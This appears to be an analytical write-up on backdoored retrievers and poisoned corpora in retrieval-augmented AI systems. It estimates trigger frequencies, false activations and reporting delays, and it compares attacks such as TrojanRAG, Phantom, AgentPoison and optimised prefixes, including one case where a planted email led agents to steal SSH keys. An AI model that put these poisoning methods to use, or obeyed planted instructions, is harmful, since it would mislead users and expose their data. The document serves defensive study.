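| Trigger | Query text | Passage text | Retriever and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token ("cf") | Stands out to perplexity filters (LM) | Untested; TrojanRAG's passages are fluent | Reconstruction sometimes works (LM) |
| Stock phrase ("Can you tell me") | Untested | Untested; TrojanRAG's passages are fluent | Older reconstruction methods do poorly on a similar phrase (LM) |
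| Common word ("author") | Nothing unusual to find | No planted passage | Results vary between detectors |
| Uncommon ordinary word ("orchid") | ONION removes much of the effect (LM) | Untested | Untested |
| Optimised phrase (AgentPoison) | Almost invisible in whole requests | Planted records contain the same phrase | Retriever unaltered; planted records cluster by design |
| Several ordinary words together | Untested | Untested | CROW weakens the backdoor without identifying it (LM) |
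| Grammatical errors | Paraphrasing removes them; ONION untested | Filter based on GPT-2 fails | Filter on vector length fails; reconstruction untested |
| Name (Phantom) | Nothing unusual to find | Perplexity filter catches all retrieved passages | Retriever unaltered; filter on vector length works for Contriever, rarely for DPR |
| Topic, planted passages (BadRAG) | Nothing unusual to find | Passages contain some meaningless text | Retriever unaltered |
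| Topic, altered retriever | Nothing unusual to find | Untested | Untested |
| Common word tied to a token in code | Nothing unusual to find | KillBadCode recognises the earlier attacks' tokens for "file" and "get", but none of VenomRACG's | Activation clustering catches 55% to 95%, spectral signatures 0% to 15%; reconstruction untested |

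## How often ordinary users would set off each trigger

Suppose a service receives N queries a day, a share p of them contain the trigger, and the attack succeeds on a share s of those. The expected number of activations a day is

N × p × s

Most backdoor studies measure s and say nothing about p. A full count also needs two corrections. Attacker passages appear for some clean queries too (a share f), and an unaltered retriever would return some planted passages anyway, for a share s₀ of triggered queries and f₀ of clean ones. The number of affected queries that the backdoor adds is therefore

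N × [p × (s − s₀) + (1 − p) × (f − f₀)]

The second term is easy to overlook because f is usually small, but it applies to nearly all the queries.

### Question words, names and topics

The best public counts of common words come from MS MARCO, a collection of Bing questions. Bajaj and colleagues report that 35.0% of the questions contain "what", 16.8% "how", 3.3% "who", 2.7% "when" and 1.7% "why". Even "why" would appear in about 1,700 of 100,000 such questions.

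These shares cover only questions, because the researchers removed other kinds of query. Someone who wants to know Barack Obama's age may type only "barack obama age", so the share of all searches that contain "how" is probably lower. The categories add up to 100%, which suggests that a question with both "what" and "how" counts only once.

There is no comparable figure for names. Bajaj and colleagues classify 5.8% of the questions as "person" because the answer is a person, whether or not the question names one. Chaudhari and colleagues chose brands and celebrities for Phantom because such names are frequent in real queries, but they do not report how frequent. They tested each name on 25 questions from a collection of about a million, so each name appears in at least 0.0025% of them. The figure for "iPhone" is surely much higher. The studies of topic triggers do not count queries on their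 topics either.

A name's frequency also depends on the service. "Xbox" might appear in a quarter of the questions to a games shop's chatbot and in none of those to a hospital's. The same is true of supposedly meaningless tokens. Two of TrojanRAG's triggers are "mn", the postal abbreviation for Minnesota, and "cf", which doctors and patients use for cystic fibrosis. Some retrievers ignore capitalization, so they treat "CF" and "cf" as the same. If one query in 10,000 contained such an abbreviation, a service with 100,000 queries a day would receive ten of them daily. They might not all activate the backdoor, because TrojanRAG's attacker inserts the token three times.

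### Spelling and grammar in real queries

Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Whispers in Grammars*, a later version of the grammar study, that precise data on errors in searches is unavailable. They instead cite figures of 39 mistakes per 100 words in social media posts and 13.5 in emails, taken from the proofreading tool Grammarly and a marketing news site. From these they infer that errors in queries are likely to be common.

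The figures do not carry over to queries. One problem is the unit, since p is a share of queries, not of words. According to *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022), the average query has 5.94 words in MS MARCO and 9.20 in Natural Questions. If each word is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the share of n-word queries with at least one mistake is

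1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

For MS MARCO, this means 58% of searches would contain a mistake at the email rate and 95% at the social media rate, though the second figure is hard to believe.

The Grammarly counts also seem to cover more than grammar. Long and colleagues took their errors from essays by language learners, in which about 6% of the words were wrong. Ordinary emails are unlikely to contain twice as many grammatical errors as those essays, so the email figure probably includes mistakes in things like punctuation and capitalization, which matter little in a search box.

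Finally, many queries are not sentences. *Starting Conversations with Search Engines* (2023) compares four search interfaces. In three of them, only 11% to 18% of participants wrote complete sentences, compared with 43% in the fourth. A backdoored retriever might treat a keyword query such as "windows laptop 8gb RAM" as ungrammatical, because the query has no verb or article and the attacker's errors include missing articles. The grammar experiments used full questions, so they do not show whether this happens.

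Direct counts exist for misspellings. Google reports that one search query in ten is misspelled. *Question Answering for Complex Electronic Health Records Database using Unified Encoder-Decoder Architecture* (2021) gives a rate of 10% to 15%, citing a 2004 study by Cucerzan and Brill. The wording doesn't make clear whether this is a share of words or of queries, but Google's figure is consistent with a share of queries.

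Faruqui and Das (2018), in *Identifying Well-formed Natural Language Questions*, asked five people to judge whether each of 25,100 queries from the question-and-answer site WikiAnswers was well-formed. In the test set, 61.5% were not. That share is too high to use for p, because a query could fail for being a fragment ("headache evenings?"), a command or misspelled, and it passed only if at least four of the five judges approved. Some of the failures contain the kind of mistake that the backdoor needs, such as "What sort of work did Edvard Munch made?", but Faruqui and Das do not say how many. About 6 in 100 queries contained misspellings, a lower rate than in Google's data.

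Spelling rates are only a rough guide to p for the grammar backdoor. The backdoor was trained on mistakes that students had made repeatedly, which probably don't include a random misspelling like "disscoverd". But the attack does not depend on learners' mistakes, since it worked only slightly less well with a second collection of errors that Long and colleagues attribute to native speakers. Without a measured rate, 5% and 15% of queries are reasonable values to try.

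### A service with 100,000 queries a day

While preparing a test of detectors, Xu and colleagues found that the trigger "author" appears as a separate word in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions and 3.0% of questions in MuSiQue, a set whose questions combine several facts. They kept these proportions in their samples of 1,000 questions from each set, which contain 8 and 30 such questions. Trivia enthusiasts wrote the TriviaQA questions, and researchers built MuSiQue by linking simpler questions, so neither set is a record of real searches.

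The table uses N = 100,000. An attack succeeds for "author" if the attacker's chosen passage appears in the top three results, and for "file" and the grammatical errors if any planted passage appears in the top five. The figures in the "file" row come from the code-search study by Li and colleagues.

| Trigger | Share of queries (%) | Basis for the share | Success rate (%) | Activations a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
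| "how" | 16.8 | Bing questions | not measured | up to 16,800 |
| "file" | 6.3 | code-search test queries | 39.4 | 2,480 |
| "author" | 3.0 | MuSiQue | about 100 | 3,000 |
| "author" | 0.8 | TriviaQA | about 100 | 800 |
| Grammatical errors | 15 | assumption | 18.9 | 2,840 |
| Grammatical errors | 5 | assumption | 18.9 | 950 |
| Nonsense token | close to 0 | assumption | varies | close to 0 |

If p is uncertain by a factor of three, so is the result, and that factor is larger than most of the differences in success rate that the studies discuss. The grammar backdoor succeeds less than a fifth as often as the "author" backdoor, but it could affect more people if errors are common enough.

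Only some activations turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In the test on questions that already contained "author", the share of exactly correct answers on TriviaQA fell by 12 to 16 percentage points, depending on the retriever. Of 800 users a day who typed the word, about 100 to 125 would therefore get a wrong answer because of the trigger. The rest would have got a wrong answer anyway or would still get a correct one despite the bad search results. On HotpotQA the drop was 27 to 31 points. If the drop on MuSiQue were similar, 3,000 triggered queries would produce about 800 to 930 additional wrong answers.

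### Passages that appear without the trigger

The backdoor that returns the Pavia Cathedral passage for "author" also returned it for some clean questions, 2.2% of them on TriviaQA with the retriever E5. On a service with 100,000 queries, that gives

- with "author": 800 × 1.00 = 800 appearances
- without "author": 99,200 × 0.022 = 2,182 appearances

Nearly three-quarters of the users who received the cathedral passage would not have typed the trigger, though this may be an overestimate. Xu and colleagues describe the clean questions as free of the trigger, but if they only skipped inserting it, questions that already contained "author" could account for about a third of the 2.2%. Even then, most of the passage's appearances would come from other questions.

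In general, clean queries produce more activations than triggered ones when p is less than f / (f + s), which here is about 2.2%. Nonsense tokens have a p far below any such threshold. A rare trigger prevents accidental activations only if the retriever has learned not to return the backdoor's passages for any other query. If a backdoor with the trigger "cf" returned its passages for 0.1% of clean queries, there would be 100 accidental activations a day even if nobody typed "cf".

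The grammar backdoor's effect on clean queries depends on the dataset. On Natural Questions, the backdoored and unaltered retrievers both returned planted passages for 0.53% of clean questions. If 5% of queries contain errors, that is about 500 appearances a day, none of them caused by the backdoor. On SQuAD, the backdoor raised the rate from 0.20% to 1.46%, which adds about 1,200 appearances a day to the 2,600 from questions with errors.

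The estimates for faulty questions also need a correction. Using unaltered Contriever's rate of 1.6% in place of the missing control lowers the Natural Questions estimates from 950 and 2,840 activations a day to about 870 and 2,600.

The baseline matters more when success depends on the language model's answer. In the Phantom experiments, Gemma-2B under attack refused to answer 93.3% of questions about the iPhone, and Llama 3 refused the same share of questions about Netflix. Without an attack, Gemma-2B already refused 52.0% and Llama 3 only 12.0%, so the attack added 41 percentage points for Gemma-2B and 81 for Llama 3. Shen and colleagues proposed subtracting the baseline in this way for text classifiers, and it would be just as useful in studies of retrieval.

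### Parts of a trigger

People may also set off a backdoor by typing something close to the trigger. Yang and colleagues measured this with their trigger sentence about going to the cinema with friends. They added the sentence, or a shorter version of it, to film reviews whose correct label was not the attacker's target. The table shows how often each model then gave the target label.

| Text added to the review | Backdoored model (%) | Clean model (%) |
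|---|---|---|
| The whole trigger sentence | 96.0 | 6.2 |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.4 | 6.9 |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.7 | 6.7 |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.6 | 5.8 |

Hardly anyone would write the whole sentence by chance, but many people might write one of the first two fragments. If 50 of 100,000 reviews contained the fragment about friends and none contained the full sentence, the trigger's natural frequency would be zero, but the backdoor would activate about 47 times. Across five datasets, fragments of sentence triggers activated the backdoor at average rates between 55% and 99%.

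Yang and colleagues reduced false triggering by training the model on incomplete triggers. Their trigger required three words, and the training data included correctly labeled texts with only two of them. The average false triggered rate fell to between 4% and 10%. For film reviews it was 8.4%, only about two points above the clean model's error rate on the same kind of text.

Bagwe and colleagues tested each half of their two-part trigger separately. Without the rare token, biased answers for the target group still rose by 22 points. The AgentPoison experiments included reworded phrases, and TrojanRAG's backdoor responded to some triggers that were not used in training. But no retrieval study seems to report a false triggered rate for a range of phrases users might plausibly write. A test for "author" could include "authors", "co-author", "writer" and "who wrote".

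The test would need each phrase's frequency in real queries and the rate at which it activates the backdoor. If "writer" appeared in 0.5% of queries and activated the backdoor 30% of the time, it would add 150 activations a day to the 800 from "author".

The false activation rates in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* combine the two measurements, because the researchers ran unmodified queries through their backdoored language models. At 100,000 queries a day, the one-word triggers would cause 800 to 1,200 false activations a day, and the five-word triggers about 100. The estimate for five-word triggers is imprecise because the measured rate, 0.1% of 5,000 queries, amounts to only five activations. The queries came from Alpaca, a set of instructions written mostly by a language model, so they may not resemble what people type.

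### How soon somebody would report it

If the backdoor harms H users a day and each reports the problem with probability r, the average wait for the first report is

1 / (H × r) days

If one harmed user in 10,000 makes a report, 800 harmed users a day would produce an average of 0.08 reports a day, and the operator would wait about 12 days on average for the first. The reporting rate is a guess, since none of these studies measures it. At that rate, there is about a 50% chance of a report within nine days and about a 9% chance that none arrives in the first month.

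The table shows how the average wait depends on the reporting rate.

| Harmed users a day | 1 in 1,000 report | 1 in 10,000 report | 1 in 100,000 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 days | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 800 | 1.3 days | 12.5 days | 125 days |
| 3,000 | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 33 days |
| 16,800 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 6 days |

If only users who lose a correct answer count as harmed, the row for 100 roughly applies to "author" at TriviaQA's frequency. The wait then rises from 12 days to more than three months, so the definition of harm matters as much as the trigger's frequency.

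A more common trigger brings the first report sooner, but the average number of users harmed before that report is 1/r for any trigger, or 10,000 in the example. "How" would reach that number in about 14 hours and "author" in 12 days. After the report, a more common trigger harms more users. If the operator needs another week to find and remove the backdoor, "author" harms another 5,600 users and "how" about 118,000, counting every triggered query as a harmed user.

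The reporting rate depends on the attack. A user who asks about the US president's helicopter and gets the answer "Leonardo da Vinci" will probably notice, but someone who sees an advertisement for a skirt may take it for an ordinary one. Operators also receive many complaints about wrong answers that no backdoor caused. If they investigate only after five similar reports, then with 800 users harmed a day, the average wait rises from 12 days to about two months.

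Users may report a passage sooner if it also appears for clean queries. With the cathedral passage, about 3,000 users a day, rather than 800, would see the wrong document, so at the same reporting rate the first report would arrive after three or four days. But most of those users would not have typed "author", so their reports would do little to help the operator identify the trigger.

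## Which triggers an attacker could use on many people

A trigger that many people type is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can access the retriever or the corpus and gains something from the people it reaches. The table compares the main kinds of trigger by what the attacker needs. The second column gives the access that the experiments assumed. The last column is mostly inference, because only the grammar backdoor has been tested directly.

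| Trigger | Access | Who puts it in the query | If a language model rewrites the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense token (TrojanRAG) | Trains the retriever, adds to the corpus | The attacker | Probably lost |
| Stock phrase (TrojanRAG) | Trains the retriever, adds to the corpus | Users who happen to write it | Probably lost |
| Optimised phrase (AgentPoison) | Reads the retriever's weights, adds to the memory | The attacker | Unclear |
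| Grammatical errors | Alters training data, adds to the corpus | Users who make mistakes | Lost |
| Common word ("author") | Trains the retriever | Users who happen to write it | Sometimes lost, sometimes added |
| Name (Phantom) | Reads the retriever's weights, adds to the corpus | Users who ask about it | Probably kept |
| Topic (BadRAG) | Reads the retriever's weights, adds to the corpus | Users who ask about it | Probably kept |
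| Topic, altered retriever | Alters training data, adds to the corpus | Users who ask about it | Probably kept |

### Getting at the retriever or the corpus

An attacker who alters a retriever needs somebody to install it. Dai and colleagues argue that this is realistic because developers often download modified versions of well-known retrievers from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Models that encode text account for over 45% of all downloads there. One popular retriever, bge-m3, has more than 355 fine-tuned variants, including a Korean one that had about 85,000 downloads and one for Spanish legal text that had about 76,000. A malicious variant could spread as widely, but these figures are not evidence that anyone has published one.

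Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, consider it often unrealistic to assume that an attacker can modify the retriever, especially if it is closed-source or publicly trusted. The two groups seem to be thinking of different operators. An attacker would struggle to modify the retriever of a company that buys its embeddings from OpenAI, but a small firm that needs a retriever for Spanish law might well install one from a stranger.

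Adding text to the corpus is easier if the system searches public websites. *The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that many products list their sources to earn users' trust, which also shows attackers where to publish.

### Getting a rare token into other people's queries

TrojanRAG's success rates for rare tokens and AgentPoison's for its phrases apply only when the query already contains the trigger. Zhang and colleagues do not let attackers in their benchmark add the trigger to a user's query, because they consider changing the query a jailbreak (a way around a model's restrictions), not data poisoning.

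An attacker could reach other people through a shared prompt template. Suppose a company's staff copy a template from a public collection, and it contains an odd reference code that acts as the trigger. Every query they make with the template then contains the trigger. If 2% of a service's 100,000 daily queries came from that template, the token would appear in 2,000 of them, more than twice the estimate for "author" based on TriviaQA. Text that people paste, such as an email footer, could have the same effect. So could a web page that an agent reads, if the agent mistakes a string on the page for a product code and searches for it. These routes are plausible, but the rare-token experiments do not measure how often any of them would work.

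As with AgentPoison's phrases, someone who could deliver the trigger this way could often deliver a malicious instruction instead.

Rare triggers make more sense when the attacker is the user. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes a backdoored language model and waits for an organisation to connect it to private documents. The attacker then sends the system a question ending in a particular emoji, and the model outputs the retrieved documents in disguised form. The backdoor is in the language model, so this is not a retrieval backdoor. The retriever should work normally, and the researchers chose an emoji partly because it adds little meaning that could change the search results.

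In tests with medical conversations, company emails and computer code, the attack succeeded for 58% to 100% of queries. An attack counted as successful if the recovered text overlapped enough with the retrieved documents. Clean models also met this threshold on 40% to 44% of the code queries, presumably because a good answer often resembles the retrieved code, but on at most 1% of the medical and email queries.

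Accidental activation would hurt this attacker rather than help, since a user who received a page of scrambled text would probably report it. The attack can still harm many people, because the documents may contain the records of patients who never used the system.

### Natural triggers cannot wait

Users include natural triggers in their queries on their own, so the attacker does not have to insert them but also cannot choose when they activate. A backdoor triggered by "Netflix" works from the day the system goes live, and also during the operator's tests if those include a question about Netflix. With a nonsense token, the attacker can keep the backdoor inactive until they need it.

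An attacker who relies on a planted passage can regain some control over timing. For example, the attacker could keep a web page about a politician accurate until the week before an election and then change it, although the new version would take effect only after the operator's software collected the page again. Dai and colleagues note that an attacker could also upload new versions of a compromised retriever to change which queries it targets. This works only if the victims install the updates.

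The attacker's gain also depends on who types the trigger. Suppose 800 people a day type "author" and one in 1,000 of them is thinking of buying a games console. A competitor of Xbox using that trigger would reach fewer than one potential customer a day. The trigger "Xbox" might appear in only 50 queries, but nearly all of them would come from people the competitor wants to influence. An attacker who wants to make a rival's search service worse or more expensive to run would do better with "author", because affecting any user serves that goal.

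### What query rewriting removes

When a language model writes the search query, triggers that depend on how the user's question is written should stop working, but those that depend on its topic should still work.

The best evidence for the first half of this claim is the paraphrasing test by Long and colleagues, in which the grammar backdoor's success rate fell to the level of clean questions. No comparable test seems to exist for nonsense tokens. A model paraphrasing a question about Dracula would probably drop "cf", but in a question about lung disease it might expand the token to "cystic fibrosis", which would also remove the trigger. The effect on AgentPoison's phrases is harder to predict, because a model could discard "mitchell stadiums" as noise or treat it as something the user wants to find.

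For triggers based on meaning, the closest evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who altered a retriever so that chosen questions return an instruction to trust the retrieved text. They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each question five ways. The table shows percentages averaged over the five versions.

| Dataset | Instruction retrieved, original | Instruction retrieved, paraphrased | Attacker's answer given, original | Attacker's answer given, paraphrased |
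|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 100 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 82.8 |
| HotpotQA | 100 | 100 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| MS MARCO | 100 | 99.2 | 86.8 | 81.0 |

The altered retriever's behaviour barely changed when the questions were reworded. The attack succeeded less often on two datasets, probably because the retriever found fewer of the false passages that the attacker had planted alongside the instruction. The target in this attack is a whole question rather than a name or a topic, but the result shows that a retriever can learn an association with meaning that persists when the wording changes.

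Planted text without a trigger also works fairly well when questions are reworded. *Confundo* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the questions lowered its attack's success from 88% to 81% with one language model. In *CamoDocs* (2026), all four attacks tested stayed above 60%. *InceptionRAG* (2026) prepares its documents with the original question and reports that the retriever still found them reliably for five rewritten versions. These results support the idea that names and topics survive rewriting, but none of the papers tests a name or topic trigger directly.

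Many search agents change a question more than paraphrasing does. A paraphrase keeps the question's full meaning, while an agent often reduces the question to a few keywords or asks about only one part of it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang, Bao and colleagues, describes agents whose search queries sometimes differed substantially from what the user had typed. In one of their email tests, a planted message that began with a copy of the user's question reached the top five results only 56% of the time. In the other tests with the same model, the copied question worked every time, so rewriting does not always matter.

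Rewriting can also put a trigger into a query. Suppose a service receives 100,000 queries a day and 0.8% contain "author". A rewriting model keeps the word in 70% of those and adds it to 0.5% of the others, for example by turning "who wrote Dracula" into "Dracula author". The number of searches with the trigger is then

100,000 × (0.008 × 0.7 + 0.992 × 0.005) = 1,056

compared with 800 without rewriting. The percentages for the rewriting model are invented, but they show why an operator should not assume that rewriting weakens every backdoor. An operator could measure the real ones by comparing a sample of users' questions with the queries the model writes.

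### An attacker may not need a backdoor

Planted text can reach ordinary users without a hidden trigger. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reported 90% success with five planted texts per target question in a corpus of millions. If this method is enough, an attacker has little reason to train a retriever or look for a suitable trigger.

Chang and colleagues make the strongest case for this view. Their attacker chooses a question that users are likely to ask and plants a single text containing a malicious instruction and a prefix, usually ten tokens long, that serves only to bring the text's vector close to the question's. They call the prefix a "trigger fragment", although users don't type it. The attacker needs no access to the retriever's weights or to the rest of the corpus. The attacker's software generates many prefixes, scores them with the same commercial embedding service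 that the victim uses, and repeatedly improves the best ones. This costs about $0.21 per target question with an OpenAI or Voyage model and at most $0.76 with the most expensive service tested.

The tests used 100 questions from each of 11 datasets. Without a prefix, the retriever never returned the malicious text in its top five results. Adding a prefix made it return the text almost every time on seven datasets. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, the rate typically passed 80% only when the prefix had about 15 tokens. Success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, and the size of the corpus made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed.

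There is less evidence that the attack works on eight embedding models. The researchers compared the models on only one dataset, of financial questions. Seven models scored 100%, and OpenAI's scored 90%. All the scores are multiples of ten, so each model may have been tested on ten questions. If so, a score of 100% would be compatible with a true rate of about 75%.

In one test, a user asked a team of agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, an ordinary question about the user's email. In 80% of trials, a single planted message led the agents to run a program that stole the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. The rate was at most 4% when one agent did all the work. Another model had written the ten test questions using the user's mailbox, which a real attacker could not normally read. But an attacker could guess some common questions, such as how to claim travel expenses.

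The attacker has to know or guess which embedding model the victim uses, because prefixes made for one model often fail on another. Prefixes made with a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues also did not test hybrid search, which combines vectors with keyword matching, or rerankers, models that re-sort the results. Either might push a text with an odd prefix out of the top five results.

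Paraphrasing the question lowered the retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points on most datasets. Preparing the prefix for several paraphrases at once removed that loss.

### What a trigger can add

A trigger lets one passage cover questions that the attacker did not foresee. Phantom's attacker plants only one passage, whereas the attack by Chang and colleagues needs a separate text for each target question. Covering 1,000 questions about Netflix that way would cost only about $210, but the attacker would have to think of the questions and get 1,000 texts into the corpus.

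This advantage matters more for different questions, such as how to cancel Netflix and what it costs, than for different wordings of one question, which planted text already handles well. Text without a trigger may also cover more than one question. *MIRAGE* (2025), for example, describes its poisoning attack as "query-agnostic". An ordinary misleading article about Netflix would also match many questions without any optimisation.

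A trigger does not necessarily help an attack compete with genuine documents. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 attacks on standard datasets and on versions expanded with many more texts containing the correct answers. The table shows success rates on Natural Questions as percentages. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG-AK have no trigger and try to make the model give a particular false answer, while the other three try to make it refuse to answer.

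| Attack | Original corpus | Some correct texts added | Many correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 62 | 11 | 3 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88 | 50 | 20 |
| AgentPoison | 99 | 5 | 3 |
| BadRAG | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Phantom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacks with triggers did no better than the others once the corpus contained more correct texts. AgentPoison's collapse is surprising because its trigger phrase is supposed to move queries away from all genuine texts. Phantom's score of zero on the original corpus contrasts sharply with the results Phantom reports. Both outcomes may reflect how the benchmark set up the triggers, so they are weak evidence of what each attack can do at its best.

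An attacker who alters the retriever can do more than one who relies on a trigger alone. The altered retriever can return the attacker's document no matter how many better ones exist, as it did with the Pavia Cathedral passage. It also works when the attacker cannot edit the corpus. Xu and colleagues give the example of a system that searches official technical documentation or published scientific papers. An attacker can download the same collection but cannot add to it, which rules out both PoisonedRAG and the attack by Chang and colleagues.

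The attacker is then limited to documents that already exist, but some of those could do harm. A medical collection might contain an old guideline with a dose that doctors no longer recommend. The attacker would not know which documents are in a company's internal files, so promoting a chosen one would be difficult, although a backdoor that returns irrelevant passages might still work. Xu and colleagues tested their attacks only on a corpus the attacker knew.

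Altering the retriever also helps attackers against cautious language models, which often reject planted passages. The altered retriever built by Dai and colleagues still led such models to the attacker's answer in most cases. But that attack targets specific questions and uses no separate trigger word, so its success gives attackers no reason to prefer one kind of trigger over another.

The objection is therefore strongest against attacks that only plant passages, since a trigger there mainly saves the attacker from writing more passages. It is weak when the corpus is closed and the operator installs retrievers from strangers.

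### Incidents outside research

There seems to be no documented case of a malicious attacker using a retrieval attack that depends on a hidden trigger. The nearest example is a demonstration described in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator placed text online and, months later, typed an 11-word prompt into Alibaba's chatbot Qwen 2.5-Max. A key phrase made the chatbot's search tool find the planted text, and the chatbot produced obscene lyrics that it should have refused to give. The phrase worked much like a rare trigger, but the search tool was unaltered and the only person affected was Pliny. A security researcher quoted in the article classed the attack as indirect prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads).

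Researchers have also planted harmless material in live services. Choi and colleagues published profiles of an invented person, Vyrelin Drosamir, on LinkedIn and Wikipedia, and ChatGPT and Perplexity used them in answers. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports a similar experiment with posts on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited the invented concept within a week, but posts on other topics mostly had no effect. A likely reason is that no genuine pages compete for an invented term.

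Few people would ever type "cf cf cf", but an attacker could get people to search for a different rare string by advertising a product with a made-up name. The search system would then return the attacker's pages even without a backdoor, because they would be the most relevant ones available.

People already manipulate AI search without hidden triggers. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), online groups that post false information for AI systems to collect once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. A Reddit forum on the subject has gained 46,000 followers since January. These groups need only an account on a popular website.

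The lack of known backdoor cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a victim would see only a bad answer and have no reason to suspect a word in the question. An investigator could remove that word or replace it with a synonym, repeat the search, and then try a clean retriever on the same corpus. False posts about Trump's death should still appear when the question is reworded. If a document about a cathedral appears only when the question contains "author", and disappears with a clean retriever, the cause is almost certainly a backdoor.
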